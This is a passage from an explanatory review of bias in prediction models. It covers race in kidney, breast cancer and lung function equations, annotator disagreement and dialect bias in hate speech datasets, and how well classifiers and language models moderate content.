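The difference is much larger in a breast cancer model that doctors use to decide how often to screen women and whether to offer extra scans. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the model without race and ethnicity, using data on 931,186 women. Among women screened every year, this version predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as Black women actually had. The share of those cancers occurring in women flagged as being at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. For Asian women, the model now predicted too many cancers, but the share occurring in flagged women rose from 6.1% to 16.7%. The model's overall ability to rank women by risk hardly changed, so that measure alone would not have revealed the effect on Black women.

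These results are consistent with the case against the kidney formula. The old eGFR made Black patients look healthier and held back their care, whereas the race term in the breast cancer model raises Black women's estimated risk and gets them more screening. An eGFR also estimates a physical quantity that a hospital can measure directly, or estimate better with another blood test, whereas a cancer model predicts an event whose frequency depends partly on how society treats people, and race may be the only recorded sign of that treatment. Khor and colleagues call including race a practical but short-term solution, and note that researchers have sometimes replaced it with other clinical information without losing accuracy.

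Adding race as an input can also worsen the effect of a biased label. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help if the model predicts a biased outcome. For example, a care score trained on spending would use race to predict lower costs for Black patients, and would give them even lower priority for care.

### Giving back waiting time

The US transplant network told hospitals to stop using race-based eGFRs for kidney transplants from July 2022. From January 2023 it also required them to correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. A hospital had to find an old test result that would have qualified the patient without the race adjustment but did not qualify them with it. The patient's waiting time then started from the date of that test.

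In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed this process at Northwestern Medicine, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Of 274 Black candidates eligible for a correction, 109 received one. It added an average of 2.7 years to their credited waiting time (median 1.7 years, range one month to 21 years), and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Another 104 candidates received no correction because the hospital had no suitable test results for them. Among the remaining 61 candidates, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

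Some of the missing tests were probably done at clinics, emergency departments or commercial laboratories whose records the hospital couldn't see. Others were never done, since some people first learn that they have kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports of clinics erasing their old race-based results, which patients need as proof. Patients who missed out did not come from noticeably poorer areas than those who gained time. But the correction depended on a record of earlier care, so it could not help people with kidney disease who had not been tested earlier.

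A national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues suggests that the policy nevertheless worked. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received corrections by June 2025, gaining a median of 1.7 years. This gain is substantial because the average wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then declined slowly, in parallel with the trend among other candidates.

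The study compared trends before and after the policy, so another change at the same time could have contributed. That is less likely because transplant rates for other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began, and HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in transplants from living donors, which depend much less on a patient's place in the queue. Kidneys from deceased donors are scarce, so earlier transplants for some patients should mean later ones for others. But non-Black candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one, so any loss would have been spread across more people and harder to detect.

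### Who gained and lost from new lung equations

Lung function equations published in 2022 use one standard for every race. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), they raised the severity rating of lung disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of white patients. Almost no patients in either group had their rating change in the opposite direction.

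These grades affect jobs and money as well as treatment. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* discusses projections for the whole United States. The main changes would be:

| | Black people | White people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.1 million fewer |
| Lung function too poor for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
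| Disability payments to veterans, per year | $1.1 billion more | $0.5 billion less |

The firefighting figures include people who don't want to be firefighters, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the payment estimates. It is also hard to say which group gains overall. A Black veteran whose lungs now count as impaired may get a larger pension, while a Black applicant with the same test result may lose a job. A surgeon who sees that result could be reluctant to remove a lung tumour, which might spare the patient complications or deny them a cure.

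The old and new equations predict symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, so overall accuracy does not show whether the new grades are right. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) compared how patients' lung function changed over time. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the new equations had a similar course of lung function to Black patients whose results were abnormal under both. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled those whose results were normal under both. These findings support the new equations, but they come from a single centre. Some hospitals have adopted the new equations, but workers whose impairment the old ones underrated have not received a correction comparable to the one for kidney patients. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts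 underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes a call to compensate these workers.

### Why leaving race out does not make a model neutral

Removing race changed the kidney result because the formula's only other inputs were creatinine, age and sex, which are poor predictors of a patient's race. Many prediction models have dozens or hundreds of inputs, and some of these contain much of the same information as race.

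Suppose a model predicts the cost of care. Equally ill patients cost $8,000 a year in Group A and $6,000 in Group B, because Group B gets less treatment. The model's inputs include each patient's address but not their group. Group A makes up 90% of the North district and 10% of the South district, which are equal in size.

- Prediction for North: 0.9 × $8,000 + 0.1 × $6,000 = $7,800
- Prediction for South: 0.1 × $8,000 + 0.9 × $6,000 = $6,200

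On average, the model predicts $7,640 for Group A and $6,360 for Group B. It keeps $1,280, or 64%, of the $2,000 gap between the groups without using race, so equally ill people in the two groups still get different scores. Deleting the address would help only if no other input could stand in for race, and past spending would be an even better proxy. The care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no race input, and neither did PredPol's crime forecasts. Vyas and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It leaves out race but uses many factors associated with it, and gives Black defendants higher scores.

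Language can reveal race too. A hate speech classifier may receive only the text of a post, but many Black Americans write in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. If annotators mark AAE posts as offensive more often than other posts, the classifier can learn to do the same, even with no other information about the writers.

A model that omits race may therefore fail to account for a real difference between groups, as with breast cancer, or reproduce an unjust difference through other inputs, as with spending. Developers can find out which is happening only by comparing the model's errors across groups, so they need to know people's race even if the model does not use it. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients with the same score because the hospital had recorded their race.

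## Hate speech labels and the people who assign them

A hate speech label is an annotator's judgement. No test can show whether it is correct, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues could check a care score against blood tests. Annotators often disagree, but most datasets give each post a single label, which developers treat as the truth when they train and test classifiers.

### How five answers become one label

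Hateful posts are rare, so a random sample would be mostly harmless. Many researchers therefore collect posts by searching for slurs and other suspicious words, which can skew the data before anyone labels it. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, describe a dataset built from a long list of hateful terms. African American English is over-represented in it because some terms common in that dialect appeared on Twitter more often than the other terms on the list.

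For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) searched YouTube for videos on topics such as marriage and work, and collected 77,603 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. A language model marked 16.8% of the comments as sexist. The researchers oversampled these, so they made up 41.9% of the comments that annotators read.

The researchers then write instructions, which define hate speech and may distinguish it from language that is merely rude. Most hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, but don't always choose them carefully. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the workers on one large English dataset were in Venezuela, and that its makers did not consider whether this affected the labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga required annotators to be citizens and residents of the country whose dialect they labelled, and to have been born there.

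Several annotators label each post, and the majority decides the final label. In this invented example, Annotator 5 speaks African American English and belongs to the religious minority that the second post insults.

| | Friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur | Coded insult about a religious minority | Threat against immigrants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |
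| Annotator 2 | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |
| Annotator 3 | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |
| Annotator 4 | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Annotator 5 | Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Label | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |

Annotator 5 understood the greeting and the insult best but was outvoted on both. The greeting and the threat have the same label in the finished dataset, although the vote was 4 to 1 on the greeting and unanimous on the threat.

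Voting can also exaggerate the majority's view. Suppose 80% of annotators who don't speak AAE find a certain greeting hateful and no AAE speakers do. If four non-speakers and one speaker label each post containing the greeting, 64% of their answers will be "hateful". But 82% of the posts will get that label, because that is how often at least three of the four non-speakers will choose it (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴).

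### African American English in the training data

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for this kind of error in two widely used datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. A program used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in AAE. That probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, so annotators seem to have treated AAE as rude more than as hateful.

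Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the smaller dataset wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English typical of white users. The annotators had not marked any of these tweets as offensive, so the classifier's errors were in addition to any the annotators had made. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, both classifiers were about twice as likely to label AAE tweets "offensive" or "abusive".

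Commercial software had a similar problem. Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that rates the toxicity of text, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and its African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge AAE differently if they recognised it. They collected five new labels for each of 1,351 tweets. Some annotators saw only the tweet. Others also saw its estimated dialect, or instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

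| | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race considered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. This is good evidence that annotators' answers depend on what they know about the author, and the remedy is easy to apply. However, three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also had no independent measure of offensiveness, so it can't show how many of the withdrawn labels had been wrong. Some annotators might have excused real abuse because they thought its author was Black.

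### Five datasets, four kinds of annotator

Davidson and colleagues tested more datasets, including one that two of them had helped to make. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets by two groups of users, whose language mostly matched that of Black Americans in one group and white Americans in the other. The table shows how often each classifier assigned one of its negative labels.

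| Who labelled the training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| US crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers, about half in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The classifier trained on the activists' labels was still about twice as likely to label black-aligned tweets as sexist, the second-largest ratio in the table, so hiring people who care about racism does not seem to be enough to prevent this bias. In one result that went the other way, the classifier trained on the first dataset labeled black-aligned tweets as racist slightly less often, but it rarely applied that label to either group, probably because most of the racist examples in its training data were anti-Muslim.

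Black and white users might use different words, so Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the last dataset in the table labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word, two of the classifiers were slightly less likely to label black-aligned tweets as hate speech, though they still labelled more of them as offensive or abusive. The gaps usually shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that particular words explain much, but not all, of the bias.

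### Swear words or grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained classifiers on the same two datasets as Sap and colleagues, then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 African American English tweets with a milder one. The share of tweets flagged under any toxic label fell from 98.6% to 66.0% with one classifier and from 95.7% to 56.5% with the other.

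Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues looked for four grammatical features of AAE, such as the habitual "be" in "he be working out". Tweets with these features were flagged about as often as AAE tweets in general. But every tweet in the comparison was probably in AAE, so a classifier that penalised the whole dialect could have produced the same result. A better test, which Harris and colleagues recommend for future work, would compare each sentence with its standard English equivalent.

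The swear-word result is also less precise than it looks. In a check of 50 reworded tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and broadly confirmed the effect, but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested six tools on tweets, YouTube content and transcribed interviews. Most still showed bias against AAE expressions after statistical controls for grammar, types of word and meaning.

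All the Twitter studies share a weakness because they infer dialect from text. Their detector learned which words people tweet in neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. Many Black Americans rarely write in AAE, and some users who do are not Black. More seriously, if the detector relies on swear words to recognise AAE, and annotators mark swear words as offensive, tweets in AAE will appear more likely to be labelled offensive even if annotators ignore every other feature of the dialect. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to their results.

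Sap and colleagues avoided this problem in one check by using tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race. Their classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by Black authors "offensive" as tweets by white authors. This gap is smaller than the twofold gap for inferred dialect but still substantial. Nobody had labelled the tweets by hand, so the comparison depends on the assumption that tweets by Black and white authors are equally offensive on average.

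### Annotators' politics

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE), and five were merely vulgar. Participants who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did more conservative participants (−0.44).

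The results for AAE were weaker. In the same study, annotators' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating AAE posts as racist. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, found that conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. In the first study, contrary to what the researchers had expected, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. Replacing white annotators with Black ones might therefore protect AAE speakers less than choosing annotators who know the dialect.

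Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with these ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores matched the racism ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs slightly better than those of people with weaker ones (0.29 compared with 0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) found that Republicans often disagreed with Democrats and independents about whether the same comment was positive or negative towards LGBTQ+ people, and that classifiers trained on their labels reproduced some of the difference.

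### Annotators' countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares the labels that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States gave the same 1,580 English posts. Five annotators in each country voted on each post. The labels from all five countries matched for only 56.2% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

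Some of this disagreement would arise between any two groups of five people. Lee and colleagues therefore formed random groups from all the annotators, regardless of country, 100,000 times. The random groups agreed more often than pairs of countries did on average, so nationality made a difference beyond individual variation.

Local annotators are sometimes more lenient than foreign ones. One post from Singapore called the attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, but Singaporeans did not. The Singaporeans may have understood the post better, but Malays are a minority in Singapore, so other annotators there could easily outvote them.

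### How much an annotator's identity explains

Larger datasets don't support the idea that a person's race, sex or nationality largely determines their labels, although these studies might suggest it. In one collection of social media comments, individual scores on a hate speech scale typically vary by more than two points. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports that the average score was 0.07 for white annotators and 0.03 for everyone else.

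Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with a model that allowed for differences in how strict annotators were. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. The wording of the post mattered more, and some traits mattered only in combination with it. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. The patterns differed considerably between datasets.

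This is compatible with the strong results in *Annotators with Attitudes*, which measured annotators' beliefs directly and used posts chosen to divide people. Averages over thousands of ordinary comments can hide such disputes. Some disagreement is also noise. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. They also warn against predicting an individual's labels from the groups they belong to.

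### Whose judgement should count

Many dataset makers assume that a correct label applies one community standard. A platform writes a definition, trains annotators to follow it and treats disagreement as error. This approach appeals because users can know the rules in advance and the same post is treated the same way whoever reads it. In practice, definitions do little to prevent disagreement or bias. Sap and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators disagreed widely even when they had a definition, and datasets with detailed definitions still showed bias against African American English (AAE).

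The rival view is that the people a post targets should decide whether it is hateful, because they are more likely to recognise a coded insult and they suffer the harm. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) recommends that members of religious, racial and sexual minorities review posts about their own communities. It cites Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who argue that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority of the annotators.

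Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that labeling would expose people to a stream of abuse against themselves. The labelers would therefore need proper pay, warnings, mental health support and the freedom to refuse. Someone would also have to decide who can speak for a community whose members disagree.

The greeting in the example has no target to ask, so the useful knowledge is in the author's community. A platform could combine the two views by setting one rule for what it removes and relying on people who know the community to judge what a post means. It would still need to decide how much offence is too much, and much of the disagreement is about that. In HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts with three annotators each, Muhumuza and colleagues found that 42.6% of disputed posts in the test set were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Annotators who chose different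 labels usually highlighted many of the same words as their reason, so they had probably read the post carefully but set different thresholds for the labels.

### Training on every answer

Developers can keep the disagreement instead of voting it away. With *soft labels*, they train the classifier on the share of annotators who gave each answer. If a share q called a post hateful and the classifier gives it a score p, training minimises

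−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p = q. A majority vote rounds q to 0 or 1, so it pushes the score for the greeting towards 1. A soft label pushes it towards 0.8. A platform that removes posts above 0.9 and sends those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a moderator would then have a person check the greeting instead of deleting it. The coded insult, at 0.4, would still stay up.

A *per-annotator* model predicts each annotator's answer separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested both this approach and soft prediction, which estimates how annotators' answers split. The competition scored soft predictions by their distance from the real split, and individual predictions by how often they were wrong. The 2025 tasks included irony and sarcasm but not hate speech, which the 2023 edition covered. One team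 found that information about annotators' nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most.

Results on hateful language are mixed:

- On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that classifiers trained on majority votes and on soft labels were both about 80% accurate when annotators agreed and 58% accurate when they did not. A per-annotator model did worse on the disputed posts, at 55%. However, its average confidence when it misjudged posts on the border between hateful and offensive was 50%, compared with 71% for the majority-vote model.
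- Bazaid and Zubiaga kept all three answers to each of 6,731 Arabic comments. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' views on disputed comments but further away on unanimous ones. Neither soft-label nor per-annotator models could reliably tell which comments people would dispute.
- Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped annotators who tended to agree and predicted each group's answer. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, emotion and sentiment, this worked better than either majority voting or modelling every annotator.

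Belay and colleagues scored their models against majority labels, so their improvement does not show that the models preserved minority views. The accuracy figures for HateXplain have the same problem, because a prediction that matches the outvoted annotator's label counts as wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the labels, but their test is too narrow to establish that. They also averaged the per-annotator predictions at the end, which again favors the majority view.

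The choice of test can change which system looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition to detect sexism in tweets, in which the top team on majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when the organisers compared predictions with the full range of answers. In their own experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, scored close to smaller models trained for the task but made opposite mistakes. It flagged religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller models missed implied sexism.

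Even if a model predicted every annotator's answers perfectly, someone would still have to choose whose answers should determine the label. *Jury learning* makes this choice explicit by letting a platform set the make-up of an imaginary jury, for instance by reserving three of its five seats for members of the targeted group. Developers need to know who the annotators were to use this method, and few datasets record that. HateXplain does not, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not try it.

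## Posts flagged for naming a group, and hatred that is missed

A classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse, even if annotators label every post correctly. The word "gay" is common in posts that abuse gay people but rare in most others. An *identity term*, a word that names a social group, can therefore appear mostly in abusive training examples, and the classifier then flags harmless posts that contain it. It also often misses hateful posts that contain no identity terms.

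### How a word becomes a warning sign

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration that classifiers can rate a comment as toxic because it names a group. The team worked at Jigsaw, the Google sister company behind Perspective. They trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, each marked by annotators as toxic or not. Early versions of the classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

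The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, 100,000 comments would include about 9,600 toxic ones, and 288 of those would contain "gay". In total, 500 comments would contain the word, so 58% of those would be toxic. The table repeats the calculation for other terms. The smaller counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

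| Term | Comments with the term, per 100,000 | Toxic comments with the term | Toxic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 500 | 288 | 58% |
| queer | 60 | 29 | 48% |
| homosexual | 200 | 77 | 38% |
| muslim | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| atheist | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| heterosexual | 30 | 2 | 6% |

A classifier whose only input was whether a comment contained "gay" would make the fewest errors by flagging all 500 comments that do, although 212 of them are harmless. The classifiers that Dixon and colleagues trained also received the other words and could learn from context. But with so few harmless examples, flagging comments for the identity term alone added little to their error during training. The problem is worst in short sentences, which have few other words to outweigh the identity term.

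One repair is to add harmless examples. Lowering the toxic share for "gay" to 9.6% would require adding 2,500 harmless comments, for a total of 3,000, of which 288 are toxic. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to cover the worst-affected terms, matching them by length because toxic comments tend to be short. The differences between the terms' false positive rates and the overall rate shrank by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The lack of harmless examples therefore caused part of the problem, but more than two thirds of the variation remained after they were added.

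### Testing with invented sentences

To measure these errors, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentences with a blank, such as "I hate all ..." and "I am a ... person, ask me anything", and filled the blank with different identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. This method is a form of *swap test*, which changes only the group named or implied in a case and checks whether the output changes.

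FRA applied the method in English, German and Italian. In each language, it built one classifier that only counted words, one that used *word embeddings* (numerical representations of words, learned from other text, that capture how their meanings relate) and one that adapted an existing language model. The table shows the three classifiers' average estimate of the probability that a simple statement of religious identity was offensive. German and Italian have feminine and masculine forms.

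| "I am ..." | English | German (feminine / masculine) | Italian (feminine / masculine) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% / 18% | 30% (one form) |
| Christian | 5% | 18% / 21% | 43% / 34% |
| Jewish | 33% | 19% / 18% | 47% / 67% |
| Muslim | 72% | 21% / 23% | 90% / 78% |

The averages hide large disagreements between classifiers. The English word-counting classifier scored "I am Jewish" at 9% and the one based on a language model scored it at 86%, although both were trained on the same posts. The language model must have learned to associate the word "Jewish" with hate speech before it was trained on those posts.

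The classifiers wrongly flagged 60% of all harmless English sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". They missed only 11% to 20% of the offensive sentences with these terms, but about half of the offensive sentences about most other groups. Because the classifiers associated terms for Muslims with offensive language, they wrongly flagged more harmless sentences about Muslims but also caught more abuse of Muslims, at least when the abuse named them.

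*HateCheck*, a test suite by Paul Röttger and colleagues, uses short test cases to check whether a classifier can handle things such as negation, reclaimed slurs and *counter-speech*, which quotes or answers hatred to oppose it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, reports that HateCheck exposed failures with counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, and uneven treatment of groups such as women, disabled people and immigrants. Perspective did better than freely available models but still had trouble with negation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

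Invented sentences make the cause of an error easy to see, but they can reveal only the errors that someone thought to test for. FRA notes that a German test without the words for "refugee" or "asylum seeker" could miss an important bias. HateCheck did not cover dialects or implicit hatred. Swap tests also need sentences that mean the same thing whichever group they name. This rules out most stereotypes, because an insult aimed at one group may make no sense for another.

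### Hatred without the usual words

Some people who post hatred know which words classifiers flag. FRA cites users who write "juice" instead of "Jews". In one of its tests, "Kill all Europeans" scored 73%, but adding "Love" at the end reduced the score to 45%, so a classifier with a threshold of 50% would miss it. The English and German classifiers also tended to score a sentence condemning the killing of a group higher than one calling for it, probably because the condemnation contained the word "hate".

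Other hateful posts are implicit, so their writers don't need to disguise any words. Hartmann and colleagues quote a sentence claiming that the melanin in people's skin correlates with their worth. It contains no slur and names no group.

They sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using four sets of English texts. The table compares results on HateXplain, where most of the hatred is explicit, with those on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which focuses on implied stereotypes.

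| Service | False positive rate, explicit | False negative rate, explicit | False positive rate, implied | False negative rate, implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service raised more false alarms on the first set and missed more hatred on the second. OpenAI's service, for example, missed about one in eleven explicitly hateful posts but more than half of those in which the hatred was implied.

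Hartmann and colleagues estimated each word's average contribution to the scores of misclassified sentences by hiding different combinations of words and measuring how the scores changed. Identity terms such as "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless sentences over the threshold, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful ones pass. Such associations could come from data like HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms the researchers were testing had the label "hate speech".

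A swap test gave similar results. Replacing a term for a majority group with "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that training data contain too few examples of abuse of Latino people, which would also explain why the services often missed such abuse.

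These error rates depend on the datasets' labels, which are disputable. Two of the researchers read 928 supposed false positives. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% to be hateful and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. The error rates depend even more on the choice of dataset. Perspective was 88% accurate on comments that Jigsaw itself had published, but 60% to 71% accurate on the other three datasets.

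### One threshold, both errors

A platform cannot fix this by moving its threshold. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to six posts about gay people (the scores are invented):

| Post | Hateful? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat with a slur | Yes | 0.95 |
| Greeting between gay friends with a reclaimed slur | No | 0.90 |
| Reply that quotes an insult to condemn it | No | 0.80 |
| "I am a gay man" | No | 0.70 |
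| Insult with a code word for gay people | Yes | 0.35 |
| Politely worded claim that gay people are dangerous | Yes | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the platform removes the threat and all three harmless posts, but leaves up the other two hateful ones. Raising the threshold to 0.92 keeps the harmless posts up but still misses the coded insult and the polite claim. Lowering it to 0.15 removes all the hateful posts, but also everything else. Gay users lose their own posts and still have to read abuse because the classifier scores the harmless posts higher than some of the hateful ones.

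Something similar happened on Twitch, a live-streaming platform whose AutoMod tool screens viewers' chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent it more than 107,000 messages from four research datasets, in channels that nobody else could see. With the relevant filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall and 6.8% of those in the two datasets of implicit hatred. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had missed, AutoMod blocked all of them.

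AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. It blocked "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but let through a message saying trans students should be in a separate class so that they would not "gross me out". The miss rate in ordinary Twitch chat may be lower, because researchers designed one of the four datasets to fool classifiers.

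The harm a false positive does depends on what the platform does next. FRA considers that flagging nearly every post containing "Muslim" may be acceptable if well-trained people check each one before acting. Dixon and colleagues point out that the unfairness can reverse. If a website reviews all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word "gay" will appear sooner than others.

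### Language models as moderators

Platforms can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a post is hateful, without training it on labelled posts. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared four such models with Perspective and the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. They combined the names of 125 groups with set phrases to make more than 1.3 million English test sentences, some hateful, some neutral and some positive.

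In most of the systems, a group's name alone no longer raised the hate score much. Positive sentences without slurs had an average score below 0.02 in five of the seven systems, and about 0.1 in Perspective and Mistral's service. This is a large improvement on the classifiers FRA built, at least for simple sentences.

The systems disagreed much more about hateful sentences. The same attacks on Christians averaged 0.97 in Mistral's service and 0.59 in Perspective, and scores for attacks on "woke people" ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. A lower score does not always mean a more lenient decision, because the systems flag text at different thresholds. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags text above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63.

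The hardest cases were sentences that praised a group but called it by a slur. For racial slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. Either could be right, because the text alone doesn't show whether the sentence is mockery or comes from a member of the group who has reclaimed the word. Praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan scored above 0.99 with Mistral and 0.03 with OpenAI. That looks more like a difference in policy about what a platform should prohibit than an error by either service. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites further research in which language models often differed markedly on the same content.

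Telling a model who is speaking can introduce other errors. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity to a text could flip a model's verdict, and that the share of flips varied by ethnicity. Larger models were more robust. An earlier version of the study (2024) tested four models with explicit statements of ethnicity and implicit markers, and concluded that the models handled dialects poorly. Some flips could be correct, as with a reclaimed slur, but a moderator should not need to know a speaker's ethnicity to judge most posts.

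More recently, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label 7,838 texts that other language models had written about various groups. Its labels matched the human labels on 86% of the texts. Its errors were mostly false alarms, with 748 harmless texts marked as hateful and 270 hateful ones marked as harmless.

Becker and colleagues report performance as F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed hatred and false alarms. It was 0.96 for texts about Christians, 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. But F1 also depends on the share of texts that are hateful. A model that misses 10% of hateful texts and flags 20% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.89 if 60% of the texts are hateful, but 0.76 if only 30% are. The gap between groups may therefore overstate the difference in error rates.

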